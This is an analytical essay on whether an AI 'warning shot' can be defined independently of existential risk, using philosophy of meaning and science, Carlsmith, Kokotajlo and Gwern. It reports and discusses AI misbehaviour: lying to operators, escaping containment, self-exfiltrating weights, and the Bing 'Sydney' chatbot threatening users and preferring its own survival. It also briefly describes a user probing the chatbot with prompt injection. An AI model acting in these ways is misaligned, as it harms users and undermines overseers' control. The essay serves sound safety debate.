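# Can an AI warning shot be defined independently of the risk it is meant to signal?

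## What people mean by an AI warning shot

In debates about AI safety, a warning shot is an event that falls short of a feared catastrophe but that people take to show the catastrophe is a real danger. The catastrophe is usually an existential one, meaning human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The cause most often discussed is misalignment, where an AI system pursues objectives that its makers did not intend. No such catastrophe has happened, and informed people disagree about whether one will. Many of those who doubt it say they are waiting for more evidence, by which they mean a warning shot.

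The meaning of that commitment depends on which events count as warning shots, and on whether someone who does not already believe in the danger could tell that one had occurred. Writers on AI have defined the term in several ways, and even simple cases count as warning shots under some definitions but not others.

### The shot across the bow

The phrase comes from the use of guns, and United States law still sets out a procedure for firing a warning shot. Under *Title 14* of the U.S. Code, which governs the Coast Guard, the procedure applies if a vessel liable to seizure or examination fails to stop when ordered to, or when pursued by a ship or aircraft showing its ensign or other official insignia. The person in command of the ship or aircraft trying to stop the vessel may fire at or into it, but must first fire a gun "as a warning signal", unless that shot would unreasonably endanger people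 or property nearby.

Before anyone fires, the crew already has almost everything they need to understand this warning shot. They can see the insignia, and they know the custom and what guns do to ships. The shot only has to show that the commander is ready to fire on them now, not that gunfire is dangerous.

American police policy likewise requires a real threat, known to the officer, before a warning shot is fired. In Police1's *Why warning shots are a terrible idea*, police-training writer Doug Wyllie attacks a policy that the International Association of Chiefs of Police released with about a dozen other organisations. The policy allows a warning shot at a defined target only if the officer already has grounds to use deadly force, the shot poses no substantial risk of injury, and the officer reasonably believes that it will make deadly force less likely.

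Wyllie thinks the policy is foolish because a fleeing suspect who hears a warning shot will most likely run faster or shoot back. People can understand a warning and still not obey it. He also jokes about an officer who hits nothing and tells his sergeant that those were warning shots. A warning shot and a miss can leave the same bullet hole, and only the shooter's intention distinguishes them.

An AI incident is usually much more like a shot that missed than a deliberate warning. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and engineers shut it down. Nobody meant the breakout as a warning. If the agent had a goal, it was something else, and an agent seeking power would have strong reason not to alert the people who could stop it.

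### Signs without a sender

The warning shot metaphor blurs a distinction that the philosopher Grice (1957) drew in *Meaning* between natural and nonnatural meaning. Smoke naturally means fire, and in Grice's own example, certain spots mean measles. Natural meaning guarantees the fact, so nobody can sensibly say that the spots meant measles but the patient did not have measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus have nonnatural meaning. They mean that the bus is full, but a passenger can add without contradiction that it is half empty and the conductor has made a mistake. Grice avoided the term "conventional" for this second kind partly because some gestures have nonnatural meaning without being conventional in any ordinary sense.

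On Grice's analysis, a person means something in the nonnatural way when they act with the intention of producing a belief or some other effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. One of his examples fits the Coast Guard case. A policeman can stop a car by waving at it or by standing in its way. The wave works because the driver sees what the policeman wants. A shot across the bow also relies on the crew seeing what the Coast Guard wants, whereas a shell through the hull can stop the vessel without that recognition, just as standing in the road can stop the car.

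A sign is harder for its audience to interpret when nobody sent it. Anyone can learn a convention in a sentence, but reading a natural sign requires knowing what causes it. In one of Grice's examples, the spots meant nothing to the speaker, but to the doctor they meant measles. People who fear AI tend to see themselves as the doctor. Doubters reply that these people are guessing, because medicine had already seen many cases of measles, while nobody has seen an AI catastrophe.

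Grice's test shows a second difficulty. If an incident means, in the natural sense, that advanced AI will escape human control, then advanced AI will escape human control. Someone who denies that conclusion therefore cannot accept that the incident has this meaning. By contrast, a ship's crew can agree that the shot was a warning and still think the commander is bluffing. Ordinary evidence is weaker than a natural sign in Grice's strict sense because it makes a conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it, so someone can accept the evidence and still doubt the conclusion.

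People also use the phrase for signs that nobody sent. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how its writer ate several pizzas a week in Rome until a routine blood test showed high triglycerides. The writer changed habits almost at once and calls the test a warning shot, though they add that it changed nothing in what they knew and only made the future feel real. An event can apparently move someone to act while hardly changing their beliefs, which matters for the definitions below.

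Some AI warnings do have a human sender. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expects that researchers may work hard to provoke bad behaviour from AI systems in environments they can control. Those who publish the results often mean them as warnings. Grice compares showing Mr X a photograph of Mrs X with another man to showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would have had its effect even if Mr X had come across it by accident, but the drawing has that effect only if Mr X takes Grice to be informing him and not just doodling. An authentic log of an AI system lying to its operators is like the photograph, while a written scenario of the same behaviour is like the drawing, since the reader has to trust whoever wrote it.

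The boundary between natural signs and language is not perfectly sharp. *Meaning* has critics, and *Natural Meaning for Natural Language* argues that instruments blur this boundary when they display information in conventional symbols. A monitoring alert that reports an AI agent's conduct in English would be such an instrument.

### The argument for waiting

The phrase matters because an argument for waiting to slow or restrict AI depends on it. People who make this argument have a low prior for an AI catastrophe, meaning they give it a low probability before seeing new evidence. They think slowing or restricting AI would be costly, and that if the danger is real, it should appear in some smaller form first, leaving time to act. Waiting would avoid the expense if no such sign ever appeared.

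Carlsmith quotes a careful version of the argument, which the researcher Ben Garfinkel put forward in 2020. Garfinkel argues that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then presumably, or hopefully, not go ahead with systems that keep failing in horrible and confusing ways, and they would have the warning they need to work on solutions. Even people who want AI development halted at once understand the argument's appeal. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says people want more evidence partly because the harm AI does now contrasts so sharply with the harm the post predicts.

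The argument's first assumption is that dangerous systems will give themselves away early. Carlsmith thinks some will, because weaker systems are worse at foreseeing that people will catch them and so are more likely to misbehave in detectable ways. But he expects such incidents to become rarer as systems improve, whether or not anyone has fixed the underlying problem, because more capable systems can better predict which attempts humans would detect. Observers might then conclude that the earlier trouble came from a lack of intelligence and had gone away. In a footnote, he adds that the awareness that makes power look useful to an AI agent may be closely related to the awareness that lets it avoid getting caught. In that case, the period of open misbehaviour could be very short or never happen.

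Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes on the future of AI, made a similar point about the most dramatic incidents. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked readers of the AI Alignment Forum for likely examples because he could think of few. He saw only a narrow range of ability between a system too stupid to do frightening damage and one too smart to fail if it tried to take over, and he thought a system in that range would probably realise this and wait. A commenter disagreed and expected many visible failures, such as AI employees embezzling funds, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. But the commenter also thought people would gradually eliminate such failures until only those of patient, treacherous systems remained. In that case, the outcome would depend on how far people were willing to generalise from the early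 failures to the late ones.

Anyone who waits for a warning also assumes that there will be time to use it and that people will use it well. Carlsmith prefers early warning shots because, if highly capable systems arrive soon after the first serious incident, the evidence has little time to influence research and policy. He concedes that some decisions, such as recalling a product, can be quick. A response may also only appear to fix the problem. In Carlsmith's example, developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. Some companies or states may continue despite the warning, because they think the risk is lower or because they are willing to take it.

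These are reasons not to rely on a warning, but they do not show that none will come. Garfinkel's conditional claim still stands for anyone who expects slow progress and clumsy early systems. But both sides talk as though they would recognize a warning shot.

### The definitions in use

AISafety.info, an educational website, credits Paul Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like" with the first use of the term in the AI safety literature. Later writers have used the term for different things.

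Carlsmith defines warning shots by a type of behaviour. They are cases in which people see and correct misaligned power-seeking in comparatively weak AI systems that are strategically aware, meaning that the systems understand well enough what they could gain from having power over people. His examples are lying to humans, breaking out of contained environments, getting unauthorised access to resources and manipulating the reward signal used in training. He says the language model GPT-3 giving false information does not qualify. He separately claims that warning shots are "important evidence" about how well current training methods work, and plausibly about the wider danger. Keeping the definition and the claim apart is useful because a reader can accept that an incident was a warning shot in his sense and still dispute what it shows.

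Kokotajlo defines a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, including governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI. His example is an AI system about as smart as a very smart politician that tries to take over the world but takes over only North Korea. In an edit, he specified that "substantial" means changing the minds of more than half of the relevant people who are sceptical or dismissive at the time. The commenter who gave the example of embezzling AI employees called this a high bar. COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about pandemics, and under this definition there might never be another warning shot for any existential risk.

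Philosophers call this sort of definition response-dependent because it picks a thing out by the reaction it causes, much as "funny" picks out whatever amuses people. The page *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also uses "warning shot" this way, for major events that raise more alarm about AI.

The EA Forum's reference entry *Warning shot*, last edited in September 2023, defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by increasing concern about future catastrophes. A catastrophe that set off a panicked arms race would not qualify, because the concern it caused would not have made the world safer. The entry's revision history shows that earlier versions referred to concern about *similar* future catastrophes. The editors have since dropped "similar", so the current definition does not require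 people to worry about the same kind of catastrophe as the one that occurred.

The EA Forum entry uses "warning sign" for milder events. The term covers any event that increases concern about a particular existential risk, even the publication of an exceptionally persuasive book. The entry also lists "fire alarm", AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a signal that makes it common knowledge that people may now act. According to the entry, writers use these two terms and "warning shot" interchangeably.

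AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* defines the term as an AI-caused event that inspires greatly increased concern about existential risk from AI. A footnote distinguishes a broad sense, which covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern, from a narrow sense, which requires disastrous consequences such as mass death. Its example of a warning shot in only the broad sense is an AI system that tries to break out of its safeguards but is caught before it does any harm. The example doesn't mention anyone becoming concerned, so the attempt seems to count as a warning shot because of what the AI did, even though the definition depends on how people react.

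The site calls the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant a notable warning shot. But AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger's catalogue of comparable events in other technologies, rates the harm from that accident as too small to measure. The accident therefore doesn't qualify as a warning shot in the narrow sense or by the EA Forum's definition.

Heninger's catalogue also includes two terms for events that affect people's readiness to act, not only their beliefs. Neither term requires that anyone was in danger. A "galvanizing event" makes people more willing to act. A "Sputnik moment" makes people say collectively that they need to do something and sets a new course, especially when a country discovers that a rival has technology it lacks.

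The definitions refer to four different things: features of the event, its value as evidence, its effect on belief and its effect on action. The table groups the definitions by kind and applies each kind to three invented cases.

| What the definition points to | Where it appears | A real warning that people ignore | A hoax that frightens everyone | An AI disaster that people blame on something else |
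|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the event | Carlsmith; the harm condition in the EA Forum entry and in AISafety.info's narrow sense | Yes, if the features are behavioural; no, if they include mass harm | No | Yes, unless people must also see AI's part in it |
| Value as evidence | Carlsmith's further claim; *Warning shots for AI existential risk* | Yes | No, though it looks like evidence until someone exposes it | Only for those who know the true cause |
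| Effect on belief | Kokotajlo; AISafety.info's broad sense; the EA Forum's "warning sign" | No | Yes, unless AI must have caused the event | No |
| Effect on action | "Galvanizing event" and "Sputnik moment" in AI Impacts | No | Yes, if the fright leads people to act | No, as far as AI is concerned |

The second row has the least support, because no published definition here rests on evidence alone. Carlsmith adds the point about evidence as a separate claim, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes warning shots as events that could resolve the impasse with people waiting for more evidence, often by causing less-than-existential harm.

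### Three test cases

In the first case, an AI agent of moderate ability lies to its operators and tries to copy itself out of a test environment to pursue an objective it picked up in training. Engineers stop it and publish an accurate account, but readers are unconcerned. Carlsmith would clearly count this as a warning shot, and Kokotajlo would not. Ordinary usage fits Carlsmith's view, since people speak of ignored warnings, which would be a contradiction if a warning were defined purely by how people respond to it. Carlsmith draws a comparison with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to give it high-level attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. The problem has continued to grow. It would be strange to say that the early calculations became a warning only once enough people had started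 to worry.

For the second case, suppose a prankster forges logs in which an AI system plots to seize a power grid. The forgery convinces most sceptics, and a parliament passes a law before anyone discovers it. Grice describes the same method: a man leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. The handkerchief doesn't mean anything in either of Grice's senses, because the trick works only if the man's intention stays hidden. The hoax still counts as a warning shot under Kokotajlo's definition, which requires only an event that changes enough minds. AISafety.info's definition excludes it by requiring that AI caused the event, which is a condition on the event itself.

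Real events with little bearing on the actual danger have changed policy before by frightening people. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the warning signs for genetically modified crops, but rates its relevance to genetic modification as low, since cattle caught the disease from feed made of meat and bone. Even so, opposition to modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, supermarkets withdrew the products, and national bans added up to a de facto moratorium. The catalogue also lists the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which harmed nobody, with the same low relevance and the same result. Heninger rates relevance, harm and result separately, which is probably right for events like these, because one rating is a poor guide to the others.

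In the third case, an AI system causes a pandemic and investigators blame a human laboratory accident. The event is highly relevant to AI risk, but nobody learns anything about AI from it. Belief and action definitions exclude it, as does Carlsmith's, which requires that people see and correct the misbehaviour. But if the pandemic frightened governments into better biosecurity and so lowered existential risk, it would meet every condition in the EA Forum's current entry, even though the warning would be about the wrong technology. Doubt about a cause can also persist for years. For the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, AI Impacts lists the relevance to virus research as "unclear" and reports some efforts to ban the riskiest experiments but no significant policy change.

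The waiting argument needs a definition based on evidence. Doubters who ask for a warning shot are asking for a reason to believe in the danger, and a definition based on an event's effect on belief cannot give them one. A doubter who used Kokotajlo's threshold would wait to change their mind until more than half of the people who share their doubts had changed theirs. If every doubter did this, none would be the first to change their mind. Counting the people who change their minds does make sense for Kokotajlo's purpose, which was to learn which events might persuade people.

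Defining a warning shot by its features avoids the problem, but someone has to choose the features. The obvious reason to choose misaligned power-seeking over bad arithmetic or rude replies is a theory about where the danger lies, which doubters have not accepted. A critic could therefore object that the definition is circular, since perhaps only someone who already believes in the danger can recognise the event that is supposed to prove it.

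## The argument that the definition is circular

The bluntest form of this objection comes from Gwern (2024), in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, says that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that people who ask for one are asking to be convinced of a risk "by an event which convinces me of that risk". Gwern wrote this as a forum comment about a misbehaving chatbot and never laid out the steps formally, but they run roughly like this:

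1. In a warning shot, nothing bad happened that time.
2. A harmless event looks like a trivial bug to anyone who does not already have a theory on which it is dangerous.
3. The people who demand a warning shot do not have such a theory.
4. So "warning shot" names a conclusion that people reach about an event, not something they observe, and to demand one is to agree to be convinced by whatever convinces you.

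If the argument is correct, the case for waiting fails, because doubters who promise to act after a warning shot would have no way to tell when one had happened.

### Sydney

Gwern's example is a chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It ran on an OpenAI model, and Microsoft called it Sydney internally. Users soon posted screenshots of replies that insulted and threatened them. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected many of these in a LessWrong post, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He could not be certain all of them were real, but he thought they would be hard to fake.

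When one user asked where a film was showing nearby, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone had a virus and wrote, "You have not been a good user." After an engineering student named Marvin von Hagen published the chatbot's confidential instructions, it told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you." Tangermann reported in *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It* that the chatbot also wrote that it would probably choose its own survival over his if it had to choose.

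Some people took Bing's threats seriously, and one blog post was titled *Bing's threats are a warning shot*. Others found them funny. One reader of Boing Boing's *Bing: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first"* commented "Bing around and find out", and another wrote "nearly peed myself laughing" about the buttons in a screenshot. Gwern recalls that people set Sydney's lines to music. In August 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY".

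Microsoft treated the threats as a fault in the product. A commenter in the thread under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* quotes the company's review of the first seven days. Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes answered in the user's tone, which could lead to a style the company had not intended. It added that most users would never run into this because it took a lot of prompting.

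Gwern thinks people will always laugh off a harmless warning. A system that tries to manipulate people and fails will look clumsy, since a skilful attempt would have succeeded. Gwern compares it to a small child who coldly threatens to kill you. How adults react depends on what they expect the child to become. Most find the threat funny because they know that children almost always grow into decent adults. Parents of a child with a severe developmental disorder don't, because they may one day live with a strong man of thirty who has the self-control of a three-year-old.

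### Whether a warning shot has to be harmless

Gwern treats harmlessness as part of what "warning shot" means. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint fire a warning shot, but the approaching car keeps coming and they kill the people inside. Newspapers would report that the passengers died in a shooting, not that they died of a warning shot.

This is right about guns but wrong about how people use the phrase for AI. The EA Forum's entry requires a global catastrophe. One reader replied to Gwern that they had always taken a warning shot to be a disaster on the scale of a successful terrorist attack, which warns of existential harm to come and is so plain that politicians feel they have to act. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the EA Forum, defines the term as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", which could hurt nobody or kill thousands.

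Gwern could repair the premise by saying that in a warning shot the *feared* thing did not happen that time. Every definition allows this, since an event can only warn people of extinction if some of them survive it. But the repair weakens the next step. People can see without a theory of AI that a thousand deaths are not a trivial bug, though they would still need some theory to say what the deaths were a warning of, as the reader who answered Gwern admits. If a hacker group released a rogue AI that did a trillion dollars of damage, people might draw lessons about terrorism or cybersecurity and none about AI. For large disasters, then, the argument shifts from whether anything serious happened to what the event means.

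### How much theory an observer needs

Philosophers of science have long claimed that an event looks trivial without the right theory. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the physicist Pierre Duhem imagines a layman who walks into a laboratory where an experimenter is watching a spot of light move along a ruler. The light comes off a mirror fixed to a swinging piece of iron. The layman can see all this, but he would have to be told that the experimenter is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil.

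Norwood Russell Hanson went further in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn from a hill. Tycho believes the earth stands still and the sun goes round it, while Kepler believes the earth moves. Hanson argued that in an important sense they do not see the same thing, because Tycho sees the sun climb and Kepler sees the horizon drop below it. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn drew on an experiment in which psychologists showed people playing cards, including impossible ones such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people identified the impossible cards as ordinary ones without hesitating.

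All of this helps Gwern. People who expect a search engine with bad manners will see bad manners.

But the same examples show how much people with rival theories have in common. Hanson granted that Tycho and Kepler were both aware of a bright disc between the sky and the ground, and they could have agreed on the minute it appeared. Duhem's layman can read the ruler as well as the experimenter can. When the psychologists lengthened the exposures, most people hesitated, then noticed that something was wrong, and finally named the cards correctly, though a few never did. Theory affects what people notice first and how they describe it, but they can still be surprised.

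So an observer may not need to accept that advanced AI poses a serious danger of catastrophe. It may be enough to share a partial theory with those who do accept this, so that both can agree on what happened and on what each explanation of it predicts.

People in the Bing thread tried to do this. One commenter argued that the threats were evidence of almost nothing. The commenter said a language model can produce the words "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without any computation inside it about killing anyone, and that text that led to someone's death would be better evidence. A second commenter replied that people who are not trying to kill you very rarely say that they are. The answer was that actors who play villains say it. Another participant cared less about what the words reflected inside the model than about later systems in which software would turn a model's written plans into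 a robot's movements.

One commenter then proposed an experiment. The user would tell the chatbot that seeing a certain actor's name would put the user's life in danger, and would later bring up prompt injection, a way of hijacking a chatbot with planted instructions. Raising that subject could turn Bing's replies hostile. If the chatbot gave the name early on, it might just have failed to understand, but giving it only after the provocation would look more like a failure of alignment. Somebody tried about five such conversations. In most of them the replies turned annoyed or even angry and the chatbot ended the chat, but it never gave the name. Five informal attempts settle very little, but someone who thought the threats were play-acting and someone who feared they were not could both interpret the result.

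People who dismiss Sydney's threats as an easily patched bug are also predicting that a patch will get rid of them. Gwern claims that the threats came back. By mid-2024 people had reported Sydney-like personalities in several later models, most strikingly in the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Gwern also gives the doubters a good answer, which is that those models probably learned from web pages full of Sydney's transcripts and may just have been copying them. People can argue about whether the training data explains the behavior without accepting a theory of catastrophe.

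A commenter in the thread gives a similar, older example. In the 1990s a well-known article explained how to exploit memory errors in programs written in C. As the commenter tells it, programmers insisted that they could patch the example and carry on, but people were still finding new versions of the flaw nearly three decades later. Anyone could count these recurrences without having a view about where computing was heading.

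People who believe in the risk still disagree about whether Sydney, Bing's chatbot, was a warning sign of it. 80,000 Hours' *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* says there is a small chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years, but that Bing is not an example of the misalignment people should worry about most. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk*, asks whether Bing's behaviour was the first sign of the risks he has written about and answers "yes and no". His best guess is that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story it had seen before and had not developed goals of its own. But *The Lemoine Effect*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists Bing among the meaningful warning signs the world has already had.

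All three take the risk seriously, yet they disagree about Sydney. This is consistent with Gwern's claim that people need a theory to see the warning, since he does not say that every worried person will see it. But it suggests that whether people see the warning depends mostly on their theory of how such models come to behave as they do, and someone who doubts the risk can hold such a theory as firmly as anyone else.

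### Doubting a theory and not having one

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people who demand a warning shot have no theory on which the event would be dangerous. To "have" a theory can mean to believe it or only to understand it, and someone can recognise a sign of danger by understanding the theory without believing it. People who doubt the risk don't believe the theory, but the argument works only if they also don't understand it.

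Tycho, whom Hanson discusses, is a good counterexample. He rejected the idea that the earth travels round the sun, but he understood that if it did, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the course of a year. He looked for the shift, failed to find it, and counted this against Copernicus. The Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away for anyone to see it. Duhem would have expected this reply, since he argued that scientists always test a hypothesis together with other assumptions, any of which might be at fault. The Copernicans were right, and Friedrich Bessel published a measurement of the shift in 1838. Both sides had agreed on what the sign of the earth's motion would look like long before anyone saw it.

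Some AI skeptics can do the same. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong post, describes asking a researcher what would change their mind. The researcher answered, "An AI takes control of a data center." This would probably come too late, according to the post, but it is a definite event.

The post also describes a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. Their disagreement depended most on whether an evaluation group would find that an AI system could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. If that happened, the sceptics' probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. A series of escalating incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise it only from 0.1% to 0.25%.

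If the post has these figures right, the sceptics would learn more from a laboratory finding, which need not hurt anyone, than from a disaster. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that harmless events look trivial to people who do not share the believers' fears. The sceptics also say that they would still think catastrophe very unlikely after either event. That should trouble anyone who hopes a warning shot will persuade doubters, but it does not make the definition circular, because these doubters know what they are looking for and do not expect it to prove very much.

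Gwern's charge fits other doubters better. A commenter in the Bing thread cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng as an example. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, Ng describes a game of hide-and-seek in which his two children tried to send him to the wrong place, so badly that he found it hilarious. The game reminded him that most capabilities develop slowly. He is sure that if AI ever learns to deceive people deliberately, "we will see it coming from far away".

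Ng does name an event, deliberate deception, but he does not say what an early, clumsy case would look like or how he would tell it from a joke. His children really were trying to deceive him, and he laughed. Someone waiting for deliberate deception could watch any number of failed attempts and find each one funny, much as people respond to the Cold War's nuclear near misses by saying that no war came. Gwern is right that doubters who leave the event this vague have committed themselves to nothing, but they could be more specific without becoming any less doubtful.

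### Being convinced by whatever convinces you

One of the two complaints in Gwern's final step is that "warning shot" names a conclusion. It does, but so do "poisoning" and "forgery". A pathologist who measures arsenic in a dead man's blood has to infer that it killed him, and nobody rejects her verdict for that reason. It would be circular only if she had assumed the poisoning in order to prove it. Similarly, an investigator may conclude from computer logs that an AI agent copied itself to an outside server without permission. A person can accept that conclusion and still reject the much stronger conclusion about risk.

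The second complaint is that the doubter's demand is circular. This complaint applies to definitions that identify warning shots by their effect on people. Kokotajlo's definition does this. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* does too, calling a warning shot convincing if more than 50% of policy-makers want to stop AI development.

Philosophers have long worked on such response-dependent definitions, mostly of colours and values. These definitions usually say that a thing has some property if it would produce a certain response in certain people under certain conditions. A thing is red, for instance, if it would look red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. People can say how a thing looks to them before anyone has settled what colour it is, so the definition is not viciously circular, even though it sounds circular. Gwern's phrase "viciously circular" is also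 too strong for the definitions of warning shots. They avoid the problem even more easily, because a pollster can count the policy-makers who want to stop AI development without knowing what a warning shot is.

Nobody can use these definitions to know in advance what to look for. "Bestseller" is a response-dependent term that isn't circular, since booksellers can count copies sold. But a novelist who asks how to write a bestseller learns nothing from hearing that it is a book many people buy. Similarly, it is true of everybody that they are convinced by whatever convinces them, so saying it predicts nothing. This emptiness, rather than circularity, is the real fault Gwern has found.

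Colour words avoid the problem because people see colours so consistently. A paint maker knows from experience which pigments will look red and can mix them to a recipe, but no such recipe exists for public alarm. In the Bing thread, Gwern responds to a list of historical warning shots by saying that there is "no natural kind there" and that people define them "solely in retrospect". Three Mile Island set off a huge backlash, though by Gwern's count at least eight other nuclear accidents were more serious. Gwern says that for every famous warning there were other incidents, often much worse, that drew no response or that hardly anyone remembers.

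The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* distinguishes kinds that exist in nature from conventional kinds, whose boundaries people draw. Gwern's examples are decent evidence that the events that alarmed people do not form a natural kind. AI Impacts in effect worked backwards from the alarm when it compiled its catalogue. It grouped warning signs by the industry whose regulation people used them to promote, which is why a cattle disease appears under genetically modified crops. But people can also set a conventional boundary beforehand and keep to it. For example, adulthood at eighteen is a convention, and election officials can easily tell who is old enough to vote.

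Someone could also make a response-dependent definition useful by measuring the responses ahead of time, as the Tetlock study tried to do by asking sceptics what would change their minds. This produces a list of events, such as the discovery of an AI system that can replicate itself, showing how much each would matter and to whom. An observer can then check the list against the news without asking how anyone has reacted.

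### Three kinds of independence

People who argue about whether a warning shot can be independent of the risk are often asking different questions. They may be asking about the definition's wording, what a doubter can observe, or whether people can act together.

A definition has definitional independence if it does not mention the risk. A commenter on *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that catching a model "clearly self-exfiltrating its weights" would be an adequate warning shot. Self-exfiltrating means copying the numbers that make up the trained model out of its developer's control. This describes a security breach without mentioning catastrophe. Fear of catastrophe may well be the reason for picking this event, but the reason for choosing a definition is not part of the definition. Similarly, doctors take temperatures because they worry about infection,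 but people can read a thermometer without having any view about infection.

Even if Gwern's argument is right, definitions based on features of the event still have this kind of independence. Kokotajlo's and AISafety.info's definitions lack it because both mention existential risk.

Epistemic independence also requires that a person who doubts the risk be able to tell that the event meets the definition. The definition "a chatbot threatens its users although its maker did not want it to" meets this requirement. Sydney fit that definition, and even the people who laughed could see this, because they were laughing at the threats. Microsoft itself said that it had not intended the style. The definition "a chatbot intends to harm its users" does not mention catastrophe either, but it lacks epistemic independence, because the people in the Bing thread could not agree on whether there was any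 intention behind the words.

Gwern's argument is strong against any definition that depends on a system's hidden aims, or on what it would have done if it had been more capable, because doubters can still see the incident as a bug. Carlsmith's misaligned power-seeking has this problem in unclear cases. So does the example of the stolen weights, because the commenter wants an action that "is really only described by the model being misaligned", and a doubter may find another description. The argument does not weaken definitions that rely only on observable events, because a doubter can confirm that a file left a building whatever they think about why it left.

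An event has practical independence if it can lead people to act together even though they disagree about the risk. Managers who wanted a polite search engine and researchers who feared misalignment both had reason to support limits on Sydney. The press soon reported that Microsoft was considering more limits, and one commenter in the Bing thread found that the chatbot now ignored further messages after a hostile exchange, apparently because of a feature introduced that day. Gwern's argument does not rule out such joint action, because it is about what people can recognise and believe, and people often support the same measure for different reasons.

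Sydney also shows a drawback of this sort of agreement. Everyone could agree on getting rid of the threats, but that would also remove what the researchers had found alarming. A contributor to *How good/bad is the new Bing AI for the world* predicted the reaction: "They shut that down, nothing to worry about". Gwern regards this as normalization of deviance, in which people get used to faults that have not yet hurt anyone, and thinks none of the patches fixed anything fundamental.

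### The connection that has to remain

An event can be independent in all three ways and still be connected to the risk. It must be connected to signal an AI catastrophe, because an unconnected event would be just as likely to happen if the danger were imaginary.

Coal miners used to carry canaries underground because carbon monoxide overcomes a small bird before it overcomes a person. A canary's fall from its perch can be described without mentioning gas. A miner who doubts that there is any gas can still see the bird fall, and the crew can agree to leave before they settle whether gas is present. The fall is useful as a warning only because gas makes canaries fall. A canary that died of old age would look the same, but its death would not be evidence of gas.

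Whoever writes the definition therefore has to get this connection right, even if the definition never mentions it, and Sydney was connected much more strongly to some dangers than to others. According to a commenter in the Bing thread, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the release that the chatbot needed more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses". Another commenter thought the episode could be a warning shot about internal practices that leave a company badly mistaken about the safety of its own AI, and 80,000 Hours agreed that people learned a little from it about how careful large corporations would be. That inference takes few steps, because if the Journal was right, Microsoft received a warning and released the chatbot anyway.

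Inferring a risk of human extinction from a rude chatbot takes many more steps. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts the same gap between incident and conclusion after almost any clear AI disaster, because a system that makes clumsy mistakes in public is probably far weaker than one that could kill everybody. A doubter can accept the logs as accurate and still ask why the weaker system's failures are evidence about the stronger one.

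## What a warning event can show someone who doubts the risk

A weak AI system's failures are evidence that a stronger system would be dangerous if they are more likely when the stronger system would be dangerous than when it would be safe. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief after new evidence, uses these two probabilities to calculate how much the belief should change.

The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, since the claim has one chance of being true for every nine of being false. After an event, a person's odds should change like this:

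new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

On this account, a warning shot is an event that is much more likely to happen if advanced AI poses a serious danger of catastrophe than if it does not. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second.

Someone can estimate this ratio without believing in the risk. A juror who is sure that a man is innocent can agree that his fingerprints would be more likely to be on the safe if he had robbed it. But the juror and the prosecutor need to agree roughly on how often burglars and innocent people leave fingerprints on safes. People who argue about AI likewise need to agree roughly on what each hypothesis predicts, and they have far fewer cases to go on.

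### A worked example

Suppose both sides agree that there is a 40% chance of an AI agent copying itself out of a laboratory without permission within five years if the risk is real, and a 2% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio for that event is 20.

Someone whose prior is 0.1% starts with odds of 1 to 999, which the event raises to 20 to 999, or about 2%. Someone whose prior is 10% starts with odds of 1 to 9, which the event raises to 20 to 9, or about 69%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from about 10 percentage points to 67.

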